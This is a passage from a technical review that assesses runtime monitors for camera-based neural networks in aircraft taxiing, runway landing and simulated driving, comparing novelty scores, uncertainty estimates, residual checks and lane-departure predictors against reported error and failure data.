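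SCOD's AUROC was very high in this test too, similar to the deep ensemble's and higher than those of local ensembles and KFAC Laplace. The paper shows these results only in a chart. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCOD almost perfectly identified the images on which the network was competent.

This is the most direct evidence that a novelty score can detect TaxiNet's errors, and the images were harder to tell apart than clear mornings and cloudy evenings. But the mix of images may explain part of the result. A network trained only on mornings probably made most of its large errors in the afternoon, so a score that only detected afternoon shadows could also have reached a high AUROC. Computing the AUROC for the afternoon images alone would show how much the mix contributed.

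The threshold is also different from a perception fault. The Mahalanobis distance of an error depends on the variance assigned to each output. If both variances are 1, as the squared-error loss implies, the distance is

d = √(Δp² + Δθ²)

where Δp is the position error in metres and Δθ the heading error in radians. A position error of 0.6 m then counts as large, although it is well within Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. A heading error of 10° counts as small because it enters in radians, as in the ensemble's score, although it could move the aircraft about 6 m off the line. With other variances the balance would be different.

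The test also covered only one runway in one simulator and used a single threshold. Sharma and colleagues did not report a rank correlation, so the result doesn't show whether a 3 m error tends to score higher than a 1 m error. Repeating the test at several thresholds, such as 0.5, 1.5 and 3 m, would partly answer this.

### Scores and errors in driving networks

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested a score on a network that turned images from a driving simulator into steering angles. They ran each image through the network 128 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and used the variance of the resulting angles as the score. This is similar to an ensemble but requires training only one network.

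The researchers drew the predicted direction of travel onto 200 randomly chosen test images. They marked an image as unsafe if a straight line in that direction, covering about three seconds of driving, left the road. The variance separated unsafe images from safe ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. The test images were a random sample from the same recordings as the training images, so no change in lighting or scenery between the two sets could raise the score on the unsafe images. This may be one reason the result was so much weaker than SCOD's, though the network, the score and the definition of an error also differed.

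Michelmore and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from 2016. Kendall and Cipolla trained a network to work out a car's location from a photograph, a task closer to TaxiNet's than steering is. The network's uncertainty correlated with its position error. The uncertainty was high when something blocked much of the view, and it increased roughly linearly with distance from the training data.

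Reconstruction error did worse in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), which used a network that labels every pixel of a street image with a category such as road, car or building. The network was much less accurate on images from unfamiliar surroundings. But across individual images, reconstruction error did not directly correlate with accuracy unless the researchers first separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Among the familiar images, accuracy rose only very slightly as the reconstruction improved. Position estimates could behave differently from pixel labels.

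Even a score that followed the error exactly would not fully predict how well a vehicle drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a weak correlation between 45 networks' prediction errors on recorded data and their driving performance.

### Landing networks that estimate their own uncertainty

Recent work on landing uses a network that estimates the likely size of its own error. During the approach, the network locates the four corners of the runway in the camera image. A second program then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these locations and the corners' known coordinates on the ground. The network also outputs a standard deviation σ, in pixels, for both image coordinates of each corner.

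Training uses the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate with error e is, apart from a constant,

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large σ. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 7.3 with σ = 0.5, 1.2 with σ = 2 and 2.1 with σ = 8. The true corner positions are unavailable during operation, so σ reflects the typical error on similar training images.

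Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained such a network on about 10,000 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches. On the validation images, a version based on ResNet18 had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel. The predictions were well calibrated, so an interval intended to contain the true coordinate 90% of the time did so about that often. The intervals were slightly too narrow, and the researchers suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

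Good calibration doesn't show that σ rises with the error. A network that always predicts a σ of 1 pixel can be perfectly calibrated if its errors over a dataset have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, even though its σ contains no information about any single image. Valentin and colleagues therefore also report how narrow the predicted distributions are. They don't report how well σ ranks the errors.

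The calibration result also applies only to familiar conditions. Valentin and colleagues split the images into training and validation sets at random, so both sets probably contain the same runways. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) split the same dataset by runway instead, because images of one runway are too similar to count as independent. Valentin and colleagues warn that on OOD images the network may be badly wrong and still predict a small σ.

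In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), some of them engineers at Airbus, tested how well uncertainty ranked errors, though not on runway images. They added uncertainty outputs to finished networks without changing the position estimates, and used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the networks had to locate people's joints. Their measure of ranking quality, average keypoint precision, is high when the accurately located points have the lowest uncertainty. It ranged from 0.927 to 0.950 for four networks, compared with 0.769 to 0.846 for a random ranking and 0.899 to 0.932 for the networks' existing estimates of whether each joint was visible. The new outputs therefore ranked errors well, but only a little better than the visibility estimates did.

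Klushyn and colleagues then applied the method to landing images, where it was better calibrated than on COCO. They attribute this to the simpler geometry and to runway corners rarely being hidden by objects. But they state that the uncertainty estimates are specific to conditions like those in the training data. A predicted σ can thus help detect errors on familiar images, which a novelty score tends to miss, but it may fail on the unfamiliar images that a novelty monitor is meant to detect.

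For another landing monitor, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke the network's internal features down into 512 recurring patterns, such as runway edges and threshold markings. A simple classifier that checked for 34 of these patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling image crops that contained a runway from crops that left out all four of its corners. This task did not test whether the scores followed the size of the error.

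Large errors also occurred on images that did contain a runway. The median corner error in the 2026 paper was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4, so some images had much larger errors than most. According to the paper, an error of more than two pixels can throw the position estimate off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path. All of these images were counted as within the network's competence, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would have flagged the ones with large errors.

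### Checking the corners against each other

The landing networks have an advantage over TaxiNet because their outputs can be checked against each other. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. Valentin and colleagues (2025) used this redundancy to adapt receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check from satellite navigation. The program calculates the position and orientation that best fit the corners, works out where the corners should then appear in the image, and measures the mismatch, or residual, relative to the predicted σ.

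In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits both ends of such a runway, so the residual was large and the check rejected the estimate. The researchers then introduced an error of the same size into all their validation images, and the residuals with the error were clearly separate from those without it. Since they tested only one kind of artificial error, the result doesn't give a detection rate for the errors the network makes on its own.

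The residual, which serves as the warning signal, can be zero even when the error is large. Suppose a taxiing network estimated the aircraft's CTE twice, once from each edge of the runway, and a program averaged the two estimates. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the estimates are 2 m and 0 m, the average is wrong by 1 m, and the residual, the difference between each estimate and the average, is also 1 m. If both estimates are 2 m, the average is wrong by 2 m but the residual is zero.

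Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give the general form. If H describes how the image coordinates change when the aircraft moves or turns, the residual is

r = (I − HH†)(v + f)

where I is the identity matrix, H† the pseudo-inverse of H, v the ordinary noise and f the fault. The factor in front removes every part of the fault that looks like a movement of the aircraft. A camera knocked sideways has this effect, so this check would miss it too.

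Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculate a protection level, a bound on the position or orientation error that accounts for undetected faults. It is the smallest limit ℓ for which the probability of an error above ℓ without an alarm stays within a set risk budget. If the protection level is larger than the error allowed for the operation, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. This bound is more useful to a pilot or controller than a novelty score because it is in metres or degrees. But it depends on a list of possible faults and their assumed probabilities. Without restrictions on the faults, the protection level would be infinite.

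The usual versions of TaxiNet output two numbers for two unknowns, so they have no extra outputs to check. A version that located several points along the centreline and runway edges could use the method.

### Harmless novelty and errors on familiar-looking images

Dario and colleagues found high novelty scores for some correct detections and low scores for some wrong ones. They trained a network to draw a box around the runway in LARD images and tested it on 2,212 simulated images of runways it had not trained on. They counted a detection as wrong if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was less than 70% of their combined area, or if the network missed the runway or found one that wasn't there.

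Dario and colleagues' novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was outside its usual range in the training images. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a similar check for a drone camera that looks for people on a landing site. Dario and colleagues also added fog, blur, noise and other changes to the test images at three levels of severity. The table shows some of their results as shares of all images.

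| Test images | Detection wrong | Rejected by the monitor | Rejected although the detection was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 67.9% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 18.4% |

The monitor rejected nearly every image with severe fog as novel, but the network was still right on about 71% of them, so 70% of the rejections were unnecessary. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. They may be rare on a clear-weather route, but an aircraft based at a foggy airport would often have to operate without the network.

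The frosted blur caused the opposite problem. It almost doubled the share of wrong detections, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but hardly changed the share of rejected images. The blurred images evidently stayed within the usual range of all four properties about as often as the unaltered ones. The monitor let through wrong detections in 32.7% of all the blurred images and caught them in 6.0%.

On noisy images, the monitor's alarm could not indicate how serious the change was. The monitor already rejected almost every image with light noise, so its rejection rate could hardly rise when severe noise raised the share of wrong detections from 32% to 82%. The measurements underlying the alarm may have continued to change.

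On the unaltered images, the monitor caught barely more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. Of the images it rejected, 21% had a wrong detection, compared with 20% of all images. Brightness and the other three properties are crude measures, and a learned score such as SCOD might do much better. Comparing a monitor with random rejection is easy and would be informative for any novelty monitor.

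Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that compared the network's values just before its output with those from correct detections in training. On the unaltered images, 38% of its rejections were justified, nearly twice the rate expected by chance, but it still missed four fifths of the errors. With severe noise, it rejected only 4.7% of the images, while the network was wrong on 81.6%. The noise probably disturbed both the detections and the values the monitor relied on.

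Together, the two monitors and a check that the aircraft was within its intended approach path caught about half of the errors on the unaltered images, but they also rejected 39% of the images on which the network was right.

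## Predicting lane departures in driving simulators

In a driving simulator, researchers can test a monitor by letting a network steer a car until it leaves the road or hits something, then checking whether the monitor's score rose early enough for the failure to be prevented. The three main studies of this kind used a simulator published by Udacity and set their alarm thresholds from normal driving in sunny weather. Their detection rates are high, but interpreting them requires knowing which alarms the researchers counted as timely.

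### A departure instead of an error

The networks in these studies turn each image directly into a steering angle, and no single angle is correct for a given image. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) add that even if the best angle were known, engineers would still have to decide how large a deviation from it counts as an error. They therefore ask whether a series of inaccurate angles ends in a collision or a departure from the road.

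Other researchers did set a limit on the error of single predictions. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool trained a monitor to predict how far a driving network would deviate from a human driver's actions. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe.

A departure usually builds up over many frames. Suppose a car with 2.7 m between its front and back wheels drives at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), and its front wheels always point half a degree too far left. It moves about 1.2 m sideways in two seconds and 2.6 m in three, according to the motion equations given earlier for the aircraft. If the error instead alternates between left and right from frame to frame, the car stays close to its original path.

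*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested steering networks both on single images and in a simulator. Whenever the two tests disagreed, the single-image errors were acceptable but the car left its lane. In a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), large single-image errors always led to severe violations in the simulator, but many violations happened without such errors. A monitor that detected only large single-image errors would therefore miss many departures.

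A test based on departures has the opposite weakness, because it ignores errors from which the car recovers. These studies count an alarm as false if no departure or collision follows it. On a wide, straight road, a monitor may correctly detect a bad steering angle, but the alarm still counts as false if the car stays on the road.

### SelfOracle's score and threshold

SelfOracle, a monitor by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, scores each frame by an autoencoder's mean squared reconstruction error. It averages the scores of the last k frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. For example, if nine frames score 0.038 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.044.

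To choose a threshold, the researchers fit a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving. Its density is

f(x) = β^α · x^(α−1) · e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where α determines the curve's shape, β its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The curve suits a score that is always positive and occasionally large. If the errors of individual pixels follow bell curves of different widths, their squares also add up to something close to a Gamma distribution. The program picks the α and β that make the observed scores most probable. Engineers then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the value that a score from the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε.

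In the paper's example, α is 15 and β is 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%. Conformal calibration would take the threshold from a ranked list of scores without assuming any curve. A fitted curve can supply thresholds for false alarms too rare to appear in the recorded data, but their accuracy depends on how well the curve's tail fits.

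### Testing SelfOracle on three tracks

The test used three steering networks: Nvidia's DAVE-2 and two publicly available networks called Epoch and Chauffeur. The researchers recorded ten laps on each of three tracks (by a lake, in a jungle and in the mountains) and trained the networks until they could drive several laps in normal conditions without incident. They then modified the simulator to add rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, alone or in combination, with an intensity that rose and fell over 60 seconds. Three networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including normal sunshine, gave 72 runs of two laps each. After every departure or collision, the program put the car back on the road.

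The researchers divided the recorded images into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before an incident. At 30 mph the car covers about 60 m in that time. The table shows the results for ε = 5%, with false alarms as a share of the windows that no incident followed.

| Score | AUROC | Incidents predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
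|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Prediction from earlier frames (LSTM) | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

DeepRoad, an earlier method, measures the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues wrote their own version because DeepRoad's code was not public.

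The Gamma curve worked well for the variational autoencoder, giving 4.6% false alarms against a target of 5%. It was a poor fit for the LSTM, a network that predicts each frame from the ones before it. The LSTM separated the two kinds of window almost as well as the variational autoencoder, measured by AUROC, but the threshold from the fitted curve was so high that it caused no false alarms and missed 90% of the incidents.

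A false-alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window means roughly one false alarm a minute in normal driving. With ε = 1%, the variational autoencoder's rate fell to 0.2%, or about one false alarm every 20 to 25 minutes, but the autoencoder then predicted only 56% of the incidents.

In altered conditions at ε = 5%, an incident followed only 28% of the alarms. This is well above chance, because less than 6% of the windows counted came before an incident. But the score could beat chance by rising in heavy rain or darkness, when incidents were more common, even if it contained no information about when the car would leave the road.

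Stocco, Calzana and colleagues expected prediction to become harder as they moved the window further from the incident, but it hardly did, even at 60 frames. They suggest this is because the altered tracks looked unusual almost all the time, and they urge care in interpreting the result. An alarm six seconds before a departure is weaker evidence of prediction if the score would have been just as high during safe driving in the same rain.

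### ThirdEye and faulty networks

Poor training can also cause lane departures in sunshine, when the images may look entirely familiar. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) addressed this case with a monitor that scores attention maps, a form of the saliency maps described earlier.

ThirdEye maps the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel. Because these derivatives fluctuate sharply, it makes 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages their maps. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the maps: average brightness, change from one frame to the next, and reconstruction error in an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. ThirdEye then takes the highest or average score in each window and compares it with a 5% threshold from a fitted Gamma distribution.

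The published formula for the change score averages the signed differences between two maps, so a bright patch that moves across the map without changing would add nothing to the score. A Gamma distribution also requires positive scores, so the program presumably takes absolute values somewhere.

The researchers tested ThirdEye with DAVE-2 on three benchmarks containing 349 departures in total:

- Extreme weather consisted of 21 laps from the SelfOracle study, with rain, snow, fog and changes between day and night.
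- Moderate weather consisted of 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten levels of intensity, but without the strong changes in light.
- Faulty networks drove 20 laps in sunshine after a program had introduced training mistakes, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. They caused about two thirds of the departures.

An alarm counted if it came in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds before the departure. Alarms had to come much earlier in the SelfOracle study, where one in the last four seconds was too late to count.

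When each window was represented by its highest score, the change score predicted 99% of the departures on average, compared with 86% for SelfOracle. For faulty networks, the figures were 100% and 74%. In one run with a faulty network, the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's passed its threshold only once the car was on the grass and the camera image looked unusual. A novelty score should be expected to miss a departure like this, because the view of the road was familiar until the car had left it.

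Changing how the program combined the scores in a window mattered almost as much as changing the monitor. SelfOracle's detection rate fell from 86% to 61% when the program used the average score instead of the highest.

The paper ranks monitors by an F3 score, which combines the precision P (the share of alarms that a departure follows) and the recall R (the share of departures predicted):

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

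F3 gives recall much more weight than precision. A monitor that predicts every departure gets an F3 of 71% even if four out of five of its alarms are false. ThirdEye's best version had an F3 of 85% with a precision of 44%, so most of its alarms were false. The paper reports an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle in extreme weather, but applying the formula to the average precision and recall printed beside it gives about 68%, so ThirdEye's advantage there may be much smaller than it appears.

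### Disagreement about the steering angle

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tried two scores that measure how much several predictions of the steering angle disagree. The first is the spread among separately trained copies of DAVE-2, as in the ensembles described earlier. The second is the spread among repeated runs of a single network, called Monte Carlo dropout, which Michelmore and colleagues also used.

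Grewal and colleagues used 265 departures from the same three benchmarks. They also corrected the earlier comparison, which had treated 15 frames as one second although the recordings came from computers with different frame rates. Each cell in the table gives the share of departures predicted, then the precision, for the window three seconds before the departure.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
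|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100%, 43% | 70%, 72% | 81%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 70%, 72% | 81%, 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96%, 23% | 63%, 21% | 88%, 60% |
| SelfOracle | 89%, 70% | 62%, 33% | 41%, 56% |
| ThirdEye | 93%, 19% | 62%, 10% | 91%, 41% |

The ensembles did best overall. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, because the computer ran the networks in parallel. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles because it computes a map for every image.

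Grewal and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two older monitors from the ThirdEye paper. Averaged over all benchmarks and warning times, SelfOracle's F3 rose from 57% in the ThirdEye paper to 75%, while ThirdEye's fell from 85% to 66%. Much of the change came from precision, which roughly doubled for SelfOracle and nearly halved for ThirdEye. Grewal and colleagues had corrected the windows and also given SelfOracle a stricter threshold. If such choices can reverse the ranking of two monitors on largely the same recordings, a ten-point lead in one study is weak evidence that a monitor is better.

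The ensembles' lead over SelfOracle is even larger for faulty networks, but the test's design may explain part of it. Grewal and colleagues reused existing recordings, so their ensembles apparently scored images from drives in which other networks had steered. The ensemble members were all sound, because the researchers had discarded any network that could not complete several laps. The members probably disagreed when a faulty network took the car to an odd position or angle. The result shows that five good networks can supervise a bad one, but not that an ensemble would reveal training mistakes that all its members share.

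The false-alarm figures are also uncertain. Each benchmark included only one sunny lap for setting the threshold, and the researchers apparently counted false alarms on the same laps. Judging by their timing test, a lap has about 5,500 images, or a few hundred one-second windows. The ensembles' threshold was meant to allow one false alarm in 1,000 windows, more than a lap contains, so it depended on the tail of the fitted curve. Grewal and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results. Both their paper and the ThirdEye paper report false alarms counted in sunny conditions but precision measured in abnormal ones, which makes the precision figures hard to interpret.

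Both papers attribute the better results to access to the steering network's internal workings, which SelfOracle lacks. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared two monitors that predict large path errors by a network that plans a car's path. The monitor trained on the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while the one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Both monitors were trained on examples of failures, unlike SelfOracle or ThirdEye, but the result shows that success with internal features does not prove that a monitor needs them.

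### The value of a three-second warning

The ThirdEye and ensemble papers treat three seconds as enough time to avoid a departure at 30 mph, citing earlier work in the same simulator. This is plausible on a dry road, where a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about two seconds and 13 m. On real snow, a car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need almost seven seconds and 45 m to stop, but the point of departure would be only 40 m away. A warning can still help by slowing the car, and a second driving system might not have to stop at all. But most novelty alarms occur in the conditions in which a car needs the most time.

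Detecting a departure one second ahead is of little use by this standard, although it counts towards the averages in both papers. In moderate weather, the five-network ensemble predicted every departure one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 70% three seconds ahead. The higher rates closer to the departure suggest that the ensemble's score responded to it, perhaps because the car was already in an unusual position. In extreme weather, the ensemble predicted every departure at all three times, but its precision was only about 42%. This would be expected if the networks' outputs disagreed for long stretches of bad weather, whether or not the car was about to leave the road.

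The alarm could not slow or stop the car in any of the three studies. The researchers scored recorded drives, so the results show when the alarm would have gone off but not how many lane departures it would have prevented. All three papers list responding to the alarm in the simulator as future work.

Recent monitors are still tested on warning time but are not designed to detect novelty. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a monitor on messages between the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving system, taken from simulated drives with and without collisions. With false alarms on 5% of frames, its median warning time was 4.2 seconds in one scenario and 2.8 seconds in the other. They argue that errors can spread between the parts of a driving system and cause a collision even when no single input looks unusual. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End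 Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that also learns from failures, but uses the driving network's internal features.

### Other tracks and small physical cars

There is little evidence that these results carry over to other roads. The SelfOracle study tested only on the three tracks in its training data. Grewal and colleagues trained on just over 32,000 images, about as many as the SelfOracle study recorded on the lake track alone, which suggests that their results come from one track. On a new road, an autoencoder might score every frame as novel even if the steering network drove well. A monitor based on disagreement could do better if the networks had learned to follow lane markings in general, but these studies did not test this.

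Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulator with a physical car but did not test a novelty alarm. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale model, on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide, and built a copy of the room and track in the simulator. They trained the same three types of steering network separately for the simulator and the physical car. Because the physical car could not measure its cross-track error, another network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm.

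Steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions on the real and simulated tracks, but the car's position on the track did not. The real car drove less smoothly and corrected its course more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and delays in the steering mechanism were responsible. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout was also higher on the real car, although the difference was negligible for DAVE-2 and large only for Epoch. A threshold set in the simulator could therefore cause more false alarms on a real car, and engineers would need to set it again using data from real driving.

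The researchers then altered the camera images with 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other changes, each at five levels. In 58% of the 285 combinations of network and alteration, the outcome was equally severe on the real car and in the simulator. It was worse on the real car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. A departure benchmark run only in a simulator would therefore give the wrong severity in about two in five of these cases, and the severity would more often be too low than too high.

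Uncertainty in the simulator helped predict failures of the real car that the simulated drive had not revealed. In 86 cases, the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track. The real car left the track in 21 of the 42 cases where average uncertainty in the simulator was above a fixed threshold, but in only 4 of the 44 where it was below. Because this uncertainty is averaged over a whole lap, it can help engineers choose which conditions to test on a real track but cannot provide a warning during the drive.

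## Novelty beside other monitors in the Assured Autonomy taxiing demonstrations

The monitors described so far used only the camera image and the network's calculations. An aircraft also carries instruments that measure its movement without a camera, such as a GPS receiver and an inertial system, which records accelerations. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota combined these instruments with a novelty monitor on Boeing's taxiing platform.

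*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why the team left the neural network unverified and surrounded it with software they could verify. Aviation rules require developers to show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else, but engineers can't trace a neural network's code back to requirements.

The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 industry standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. A certified monitor watches the aircraft or the complex function at runtime, and a switch passes control to a certified recovery function if something goes wrong (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, *ASTM F3269*, 2021).

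### Three position estimates

Three monitors in the Collins design estimate the CTE without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities that the receiver measures. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations. It takes over if both of the others are unavailable.

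A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Adding up velocities turns a small constant error into a growing position error. For example, a sideways velocity error of 5 cm/s puts the position off by 1.5 m after 30 seconds. The system therefore also uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position. The inertial monitor has to add up its measurements twice, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts it 1.5 m off after about 17 seconds.

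Because of the resets, the three estimates are not fully independent. If the vision monitor misidentifies a sealed crack as the centreline, the error can spread to the GPS estimate. It can also spread to the inertial estimate, because the inertial monitor starts from the best available estimate. Choosing the estimate with the highest confidence does not help when that estimate is wrong.

The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now. Suppose the aircraft is 1 m off the centreline, rolling at 5 m/s and pointing 10° away from the line. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and ends up 3.2 m off the line. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 m and ends up about 1.5 m off. According to Cofer, SLOW also gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors'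 outputs time to become more certain, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that the software meets those specifications. The proof covers the switching logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates.

### Novelty as a condition for moving again

The novelty monitor had a smaller role than the position monitors. The position estimates triggered the intervention. The novelty monitor checked whether the camera image was representative of the training data, and the system used the result to let the aircraft recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT.

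*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a monitor for a taxiing prototype that was probably this one. It uses a variational autoencoder and computes a confidence value from the latent code z:

conf(z) = (∏ exp(−zᵢ²/2))^(1/κ)

where the product runs over the latent variables and κ is a constant that adjusts the scale. The confidence is 1 if every latent variable is zero, and it falls towards 0 as they move away from zero. If κ equals the number of latent variables, a code with every value at 1 has a confidence of 0.61, and a code with every value at 2 has a confidence of 0.14. One possible weakness is that an image with very little detail, such as one taken in thick fog, might give a code near zero and so a high confidence.

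The monitor ran in real time and flagged unusual images. Its confidence roughly matched how common each kind of image was in the training data, which is good evidence that it measured familiarity. The paper does not compare this confidence with the estimation error.

Such a score is a sensible way to decide when a stopped aircraft may move again. An aircraft that has halted 4 m off the centreline will still be 4 m off a minute later, so its position gives no reason to let the network steer again, whereas a familiar image gives some. Mistakes also do less harm in this role. A false alarm only prolongs a stop, and if the monitor wrongly lets the network resume, the position monitors can still intervene. If novelty triggered the stops, every false alarm would halt an aircraft that might be on course.

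Certification is another likely reason for the limited role. Nagarajan and colleagues state that a monitor must meet the same assurance level as the function it monitors. An autoencoder is a neural network, so certifying it raises the same difficulty as certifying TaxiNet. Cofer notes that engineers may not be able to make even conventional monitors simpler to verify than the network.

The arrangement works less well where the network makes errors on familiar images. The retrained TaxiNet still strayed at the runway crossing described earlier, even though its training data included the crossing. A novelty monitor could let the network resume there, and the position monitors could then stop it again. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that engineers have to prevent such repeated switching.

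### Deliberately poor networks

To test the design, the Collins team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, first without the monitors and then with them. With the monitors, the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In another run, a network trained only on afternoon images steered the aircraft at 12:00, and the system commanded SLOW or HALT because of the predicted CTE.

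Cofer shows these runs in pictures, and Collins Aerospace shows the demonstration in videos. Neither source gives figures for how far the aircraft strayed, how many runs the team made or how often the aircraft slowed unnecessarily, and neither compares runs with and without the novelty monitor. The runs show that the system could intervene, but not how reliably. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) likewise presents the work as a demonstration of how such technologies could be used.

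A network trained only on morning images does not necessarily perform poorly on afternoon images. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, measured this for small networks that use the same 8 × 16 pixel images as the network by Julian and colleagues. The first four networks each trained on about 45,000 images from one condition, and the fifth trained on all of the images. The table shows the sum of the squared errors in position and heading, so the values are not in metres.

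| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Novelty was a good guide to error when a network trained on daytime images was run at night, since its error rose at least twentyfold. But the network trained on afternoon images did just as well under cloud, which was not in its training data, as it did in the afternoon. The network trained on all four conditions had more than four times as much error at night as at any other time, yet a monitor trained on the same images would treat night as familiar and probably raise no alarm.

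### The probability of staying within two metres

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai, who also worked under DARPA's program, use novelty as one input to estimate the probability that the aircraft's true CTE is less than 2 m. They call this probability an assurance measure.

Their model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities updated as new data arrive. It divides the runway's width into nine ranges and uses the aircraft's previous position, the perception network's last estimates of CTE and HE, and the current image to compute the probability that the aircraft is in each range. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on runway images with known positions, converts the image into probabilities for the nine ranges. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, the same researchers had modelled the perception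 network's error with a Gaussian process, which requires a lot of computation for images.

The novelty monitor supplies a yes-or-no input. If it flags an image, the model gives that image less weight as evidence of the aircraft's position, so a flag doesn't stop the aircraft directly. The program predicts about two seconds ahead in six steps and treats the aircraft as unsafe if the probability of being 2 m or more off the line reaches 30%. A simple model of the risk of leaving the runway then helps turn the result into a command to stop, slow down or continue.

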